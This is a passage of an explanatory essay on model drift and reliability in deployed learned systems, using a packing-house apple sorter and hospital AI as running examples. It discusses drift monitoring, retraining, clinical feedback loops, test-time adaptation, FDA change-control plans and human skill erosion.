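If a is between 0 and 1, a disturbance shrinks to aⁿ of its original size after n steps. Successive deviations have a correlation of a. If the disturbances are independent and have variance σ², the variance V of the deviations must satisfy V = a²V + σ², which gives:

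V = σ² / (1 − a²)

As a approaches 1, recovery slows, and both the correlation and the variance rise. The table assumes that σ² is 1.

| a | Share of a disturbance left after 10 steps | Correlation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.99 | 50 |

An observer can therefore look for slowing in ordinary records, without deliberately disturbing the system. But the same signs can appear when recovery hasn't slowed. If a stays at 0.5 and the variance of the disturbances quadruples, V rises to 5.3, the same as if a had risen to 0.9. Disturbances that persist, such as long spells of hot weather, raise the correlation. If each disturbance has a correlation of 0.7 with the one before, successive deviations of a system with a = 0.5 have a correlation of 0.89, even though its recovery is no slower.

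A system can also fail without slowing down first. If the packing house's customer changes the standard overnight, nothing slows down beforehand. A viability kernel, the range of states from which a system can still be saved, can also shrink without any slowing. In the earlier kernel example, wear halved the largest correction the controller could make, but the controller could still cancel a small deviation in one step, as it could before the wear.

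The method can be applied to a learned system only if something corrects the system's deviations. A model with frozen weights and no one to maintain it doesn't recover, so it has no recovery time to measure. Models that learn in use or that staff regularly recalibrate do have one. In such systems, correcting too strongly may also be a danger. One of the adaptive controllers described earlier reversed each deviation and shrank it by only 10%, which corresponds to a = −0.9. The variance is as high as for a = 0.9, but successive deviations are negatively correlated, so an alarm set to detect rising correlation would not go off.

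The agent studies by Singh and colleagues and Liu and colleagues can't show whether critical slowing down gives useful warnings for learned systems, because neither study repeatedly disturbed the same system and timed each recovery. Staff at the packing house could do this cheaply by tinting the lamps slightly once a month and counting how many apples machine A sorts before its accuracy returns to normal. If the count rose from 50 to 80 to 130 while accuracy between tests stayed at 90%, they would have reason to investigate before the next real lamp change.

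## Do monitoring, retraining and learning in use solve the problem?

Monitoring warns people that something may be wrong but doesn't change the model. The packing-house staff who notice that recovery is slowing still have to decide what to do. Retraining replaces the model at intervals, and a model that learns in use changes all the time. All three also depend on the people around the model, whose own ability to adapt may change.

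### Monitoring the inputs

An input monitor compares recent inputs with a reference set from a period when the model worked well. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews many ways to do this in hospitals. One is to train a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the two sets look alike, and a high value means that they differ. The monitor works without the right answers, so it can check inputs as they arrive.

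This comparison doesn't show whether a change matters. Larger apples from a new orchard would set off the alarm even if the machine sorted them perfectly. The customer's new standard for brown skin doesn't change the photographs, so the monitor would not raise an alarm even though the machine was rejecting apples it should accept. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccination and would overestimate the risk afterwards. If vaccinated patients' scans looked the same as before, an input monitor would not detect the problem.

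The amount of data also affects whether an alarm goes off. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which several of the reviewed systems use, finds the largest gap between two cumulative curves, such as the share of apples below each weight. With n apples in each set, it usually signals a change when the gap exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This threshold is about 19 percentage points for 100 apples but only 2 points for 10,000, so a change that the test would usually miss at a small packing house could set off constant alarms at a large one. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that detection on real X-rays depended heavily on sample size and on which patients were in the sample.

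A hospital that runs this test on 50 features every day, at the usual 5% level, should expect two or three false alarms a day when nothing has changed. It could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then be slower to notice real changes. Guan and colleagues warn that false alarms can lead a hospital to switch off a system that was working.

### Monitoring the errors

Monitoring a system's errors avoids alarms about harmless changes. Suppose a sorting machine normally gets 10% of apples wrong. Staff check some of the apples and keep a running total. For each apple they check, they add 1 if the machine was wrong, then subtract 0.15 whether it was wrong or not. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. At the normal error rate, the total stays near zero. If the error rate rises to 20%, the total climbs by about 0.05 per apple checked and passes 5 after roughly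 100 apples. This is a version of the cumulative sum method, which manufacturers used long before machine learning.

But somebody has to know which of the model's answers were wrong. A model that predicts whether patients will die within a year can't be fully scored for a year. Even for X-rays, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by radiology societies, says that hospitals can't measure sensitivity and specificity in real time. It suggests using the radiologist's final report as a stand-in for the correct answer. That seems a reasonable stopgap, but a radiologist who has seen the model's output may repeat its mistakes, and the comparison would then miss them.

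Hospitals can also monitor the wrong measure. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven kidney-injury models that kept ranking patients well while their predicted probabilities became unreliable. Suppose sepsis doubles from 10% to 20% of patients but looks the same as before. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of sepsis are now 2.25 times as high, so a patient to whom the model gives a 30% risk has a 49% risk. The AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, stays the same because their order hasn't changed. But a hospital that treats patients only when the model puts their risk above 40% would leave this patient untreated.

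How often checks are needed probably varies a lot. One study in the review used 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland. Its models for predicting deaths in hospital stayed effective for more than a year and then declined gradually, so a yearly check might have been enough.

The review also reports that GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers when researchers gave it the same radiology exam several months apart. An input monitor would not have detected this, because the questions were identical. But language models can answer differently from one run to the next, so without a repeat on the same day, it is unclear how much of the change was drift. Some of the new answers may also have been better.

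Few hospitals seem to have got far enough to face these difficulties. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* found only a small number of recent reports of monitoring in actual operation. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* found that interviewees commonly encountered drift, and its title suggests that little may be done about it because no one is clearly responsible.

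### How far back should the training data go?

Once staff know that performance has fallen, they can retrain the model on newer data, but they have to choose how much old data to keep. Suppose the packing house estimates the most brown skin the customer will accept by averaging daily spot checks over the last n days. Each check has a random error of about 5 percentage points, and the true limit rises by 0.1 points a day. The average estimates the limit at the middle of the window, so it lags behind today's limit by 0.1 × (n − 1)/2 points. Its random error shrinks to 5/√n points.

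| Days in the window | Lag | Random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 17 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

A longer window reduces random error but makes the estimate more out of date. With a daily random error of σ and a daily drift of s, the best length is about (2σ²/s²)^(1/3) days, which is 17 here. If the drift became eight times faster, the best window would be a quarter as long. The estimate lags for as long as the drift continues, like the lasting error s/g of a simple controller. Staff also can't choose the best window without knowing how fast the limit is moving, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

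Evidence from hospitals is mixed on whether models should be trained only on recent data. Guan and colleagues cite a study of doctors' orders in which models trained on recent records predicted later practice better than models trained on older ones. They also cite a study of MIMIC-IV, a large archive of American hospital records, in which retraining on the whole history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. Training only on the last few months may leave out the previous winter's flu cases just before the next flu season.

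Full retraining may not be necessary. In a comparison of five ways to update a clinical model, recalibrating its probabilities often did as well as more complex methods. But recalibration wouldn't fix a model that had begun to rank patients in the wrong order.

### When a model contaminates its own data

New data can mislead because the model's own predictions can affect them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors who see a high predicted risk give fluids and hydrocortisone, and if the treatment works, the fall doesn't happen. The record then shows a high predicted risk but no fall, as if the model had been wrong.

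Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would go into shock without early treatment. Treatment prevents 40 of those cases, so the hospital records only 20, and a model that correctly put the untreated risk at 60% appears to overestimate it threefold.

Retraining can turn this apparent error into a real one. A new model fitted only to those records would estimate such patients' risk at 20%. If alerts go out above 50%, they would no longer trigger one, doctors wouldn't treat them early, and 60 in 100 would go into shock. Retraining again would bring the alerts back, and the cycle could repeat, a little like bursting in an adaptive controller.

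Keeping older records helps for a while. If the hospital combines the records of 400 similar patients from before the alerts with 100 from after, the average risk is 52% and the alerts continue. Another 100 treated patients would lower the average to 47%.

Contamination can also raise a model's estimates. A doctor who has seen an alert may be more likely to record a diagnosis of sepsis, so a false alarm can enter the data as a correct one. In the MIMIC-IV study, repeated updates could increase false positives while the AUROC looked stable.

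In principle, developers could record who was treated and estimate what would have happened to them without treatment. But that requires comparable untreated patients, and there are none if doctors act on every alert. Withholding some alerts at random would provide the missing data, much as a probing signal does for a controller, but few hospitals seem likely to agree to this for sepsis. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, written by the developers of the deployed system Sepsis Watch, acknowledges that retraining will have to account for such loops but leaves the problem to future work.

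### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation lets a model change its own weights during use, with nothing but the inputs it receives. A widely used method called TENT tries to make the model more decided. It measures indecision by entropy, which is 0.88 bits when a sorting machine gives an apple a 70% chance of being good and 0.29 bits when it gives 95%. The method repeats these steps:

1. The machine makes predictions for a batch of new photographs.
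2. TENT averages the entropy of those predictions.
3. It calculates which small changes to the weights would lower the average, and makes them.
4. The machine moves on to the next batch with the new weights.

This can work because good and bad apples may still form two separate groups under yellow lamps, even though the machine's dividing line is now in the wrong place. Predictions for apples near the line are uncertain, so lowering the entropy tends to move the line into the gap between the groups.

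A machine that calls every apple good with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible. One that sorts every apple correctly with 80% confidence has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so TENT's objective favours the useless machine. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) produced such a collapse in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* by making the updates too large. The images had only mild noise, but after a few updates the model gave them all the same label.

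Schirmer and colleagues propose an alarm that needs no new labels. It counts an answer as doubtful if the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. For plain classification errors, it relies on roughly this inequality:

error rate in use ≥ share of answers now doubtful − share that were doubtful but right in the original data

If 30% of answers are doubtful now, and 8% were doubtful but right originally, at least 22% must be wrong. An owner who started with a 10% error rate and tolerates a rise of five percentage points would get an alarm, because 22% is above the 15% limit. The real method also allows for sampling error, so it needs more evidence before raising an alarm.

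On heavily corrupted images, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method the team tried. It stayed silent on unchanged images and on satellite photographs where errors rose but remained tolerable. It also caught the collapse, which is impressive because a collapsed model makes its predictions with high confidence. The method presumably works because the team resets the threshold after every update using 1,000 labelled examples from the original data, and a collapsed model gets most of those wrong.

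The inequality holds only if the number of doubtful answers that turn out right hasn't risen by more than the number of confident mistakes. It nearly always held in the experiments, but an owner would need labels to check it. The statistical guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't limit missed failures. When the customer changes the standard for brown skin, the machine's confidence doesn't drop, so the alarm doesn't go off. TENT can't learn the new standard, and may only make the machine more confident in the old one.

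A long period of low error also delays the alarm, because the method averages errors over the whole time since deployment. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 40% after 1,000 batches, the average takes another 200 batches to reach 15%, even with every label available. Schirmer and colleagues concede that the delay may be too long where late detection has serious consequences. They present test-time adaptation as a way to postpone retraining.

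### Updating a model that regulators have approved

Continual learning goes further: it trains the model during use, aiming to add new knowledge without losing the old. Guan and colleagues describe a hospital system that retrained whenever it detected drift and maintained its performance as conditions changed. This is attractive in medicine because diseases and treatments keep changing. But any model that learns in use could diverge from the version that was tested. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises this as a problem for the FDA, the American regulator.

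The FDA has dealt with this mainly by letting manufacturers seek approval for updates in advance. It proposed a framework in 2019 and issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" in 2024, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Over roughly the same period, the number of authorised AI devices grew from fewer than 100 to more than 1,247. According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a plan must describe the permitted changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them with acceptance criteria set beforehand, and assess their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that stays within its plan doesn't need a new submission for each update.

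Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has gone through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients it hadn't trained on, and do no worse than its predecessor in subgroups. Keeping the original targets matters because if a plan compared each version only with the one before and allowed a one-point loss each time, ten updates could lower sensitivity by ten points.

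Fixed tests have drawbacks too. *AEGIS* tested an automated procedure on repeated updates of a sepsis model. The procedure rejects any version whose sensitivity falls below 0.65 on an unchanging set of 4,067 patients and sends versions below 0.66 for clinical review. This catches forgetting but, like a limit on drift, it could also block a useful change, such as learning a new definition of sepsis. Someone also has to decide when to update the test set, and then update it. *AEGIS* claims only to show how the procedure behaves, not that the model is fit for patients.

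Change plans suit manufacturers that release tested versions periodically and know roughly what they will want to change. A device that altered its weights after every patient would need something more like the drift limits and automatic retests that the Oxford Martin initiative suggests. A new disease may also require a change that the manufacturer did not plan for.

### Can the people around the model stop adapting?

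All these remedies rely on people to notice problems that the monitors miss. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) sets out a theory of how AI assistance could weaken their ability to do so. In this theory, people practise for future problems by diagnosing the current one, trying alternatives and correcting their mistakes, and they miss that practice if AI supplies the answer first. The resulting loss of skill may remain hidden until familiar methods stop working.

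In the model, a is the amount of AI assistance, s is exploration and z is adaptive capacity, all between 0 and 1:

s = s₀ − αa

change in z = ηsz²(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Capacity grows through exploration and decays without it. The square means that people who have kept some skill rebuild it faster than people who have lost nearly all of it, for instance because experienced colleagues can still teach them. The table uses Battu's illustrative values (s₀ = 0.85, α = 0.6, η = 4 and ρ = 1).

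| AI assistance | Exploration | Capacity people can sustain | Level below which capacity collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | None | It always collapses |

Capacity falls gradually at first, but past 0.58 there is no level at which it can settle. Removing the AI may not restore capacity, because it keeps shrinking once it has fallen far enough. With these values, that happens only below 0.05, so people would recover by themselves unless they had lost almost all of it.

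A smaller loss of capacity could still matter. Battu assumes that the chance of escaping an outdated routine is roughly proportional to e^(−c/z), where z is capacity and c is larger for harder changes. If c is 2, halving capacity from 0.8 to 0.4 makes escape about 12 times less likely, while familiar work goes on as before.

None of these numbers comes from data, and the tipping point depends on the assumption that weak skills are especially slow to rebuild. The effect reverses if α is negative, as it might be with an assistant that suggests competing explanations and leaves the user to judge between them.

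*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (Battu, 2026) presents a second model, which varies when help arrives. Two learners get the same amount of help, one at the start and the other after exploring alone. Early help leaves a learner more narrowly fixed on the suggested approach than later help does, but only if people generate alternatives faster than the fixation fades. In this model the effect always wears off after the help ends, so the two models differ on whether damage can be permanent. Battu proposes an experiment that could refute the timing theory by randomising when people get help and then testing them without it.

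The observed evidence is more limited. Battu cites studies in which outside help improved people's immediate performance but weakened their memory, effort or independent skill. These results fit the starting assumption but don't show a tipping point. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), participants who held up better when an AI misled them tended to do worse when it was right. This suggests that how often staff overrule an AI is a poor way to judge them, since a doctor who ignored every alert would avoid being misled by false ones but would also miss the correct ones. The study doesn't show that using AI made anyone less able to adapt.

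Some of Battu's suggestions seem sensible even if the theory is wrong. A hospital could have doctors record their own diagnosis of high-risk cases before they see the model's, and occasionally test how they manage unfamiliar cases without the model. This would take some time, but it would also give the hospital a few labels that the model hadn't influenced.

### Learning from stress or staying within limits

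Jin and Lee (2025) argue in *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* that AI systems should improve after a shock, not only withstand it or recover from it. They call such systems "antifragile", a term from the writer Nassim Taleb. They want developers to keep exposing deployed systems to rare and difficult conditions, in simulations or on a small scale, and to use the failures to widen the range of conditions the systems can handle.

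Their strongest argument is that more data of the familiar kind can't correct a model that treats a possible disaster as impossible. They also point out that rare events become likely over long periods. A disaster with a 10% chance each year has a 96% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. But they go too far in calling catastrophic failures inevitable in complex systems. The theorem they use shows that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, someone could hold a distorted view that makes a disastrous plan look best. It doesn't show that any particular developer holds such a view.

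*R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal, comparing safety to an immune system that learns from attacks. A system would start within a verified safety margin, and every update would have to stay within it. If something went badly wrong, the system would stop and rebuild from a verified checkpoint. But small risks add up. If each update had a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the checks missed, 100 updates would have a 63% chance of introducing at least one. Cursor can update Composer as often as every five hours, and at that pace 100 updates would take about three weeks.

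The case for a fixed model with strict operating limits starts from this problem. If the model is fixed, its test results continue to describe the model in use, and engineers can investigate a failure without first working out which version caused it. Updates can also fail to fix the fault they were written for, as several of Waymo's software fixes did. Jin and Lee acknowledge the view that a fixed level of risk is worth accepting for simpler certification, but reply that it neglects rare catastrophes. However, a limit that takes a system out of service in unfamiliar conditions would also prevent some of those catastrophes.

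The two positions differ less than they seem to. Jin and Lee would keep the usual safeguards and accept that robustness may be enough in stable environments. A developer could also expose a copy of the model to stress in simulation while the approved version stayed fixed, and release the improved copy only after it passed the same tests.

Operating limits work best when staff can enforce them and can tell when the system has crossed one. The packing house can lock its lamps to white and stop the machine if a bulb fails. It can't control the customer's taste, and no sensor on the machine would detect a change in it, so staff have to keep asking the customer to grade a few apples.
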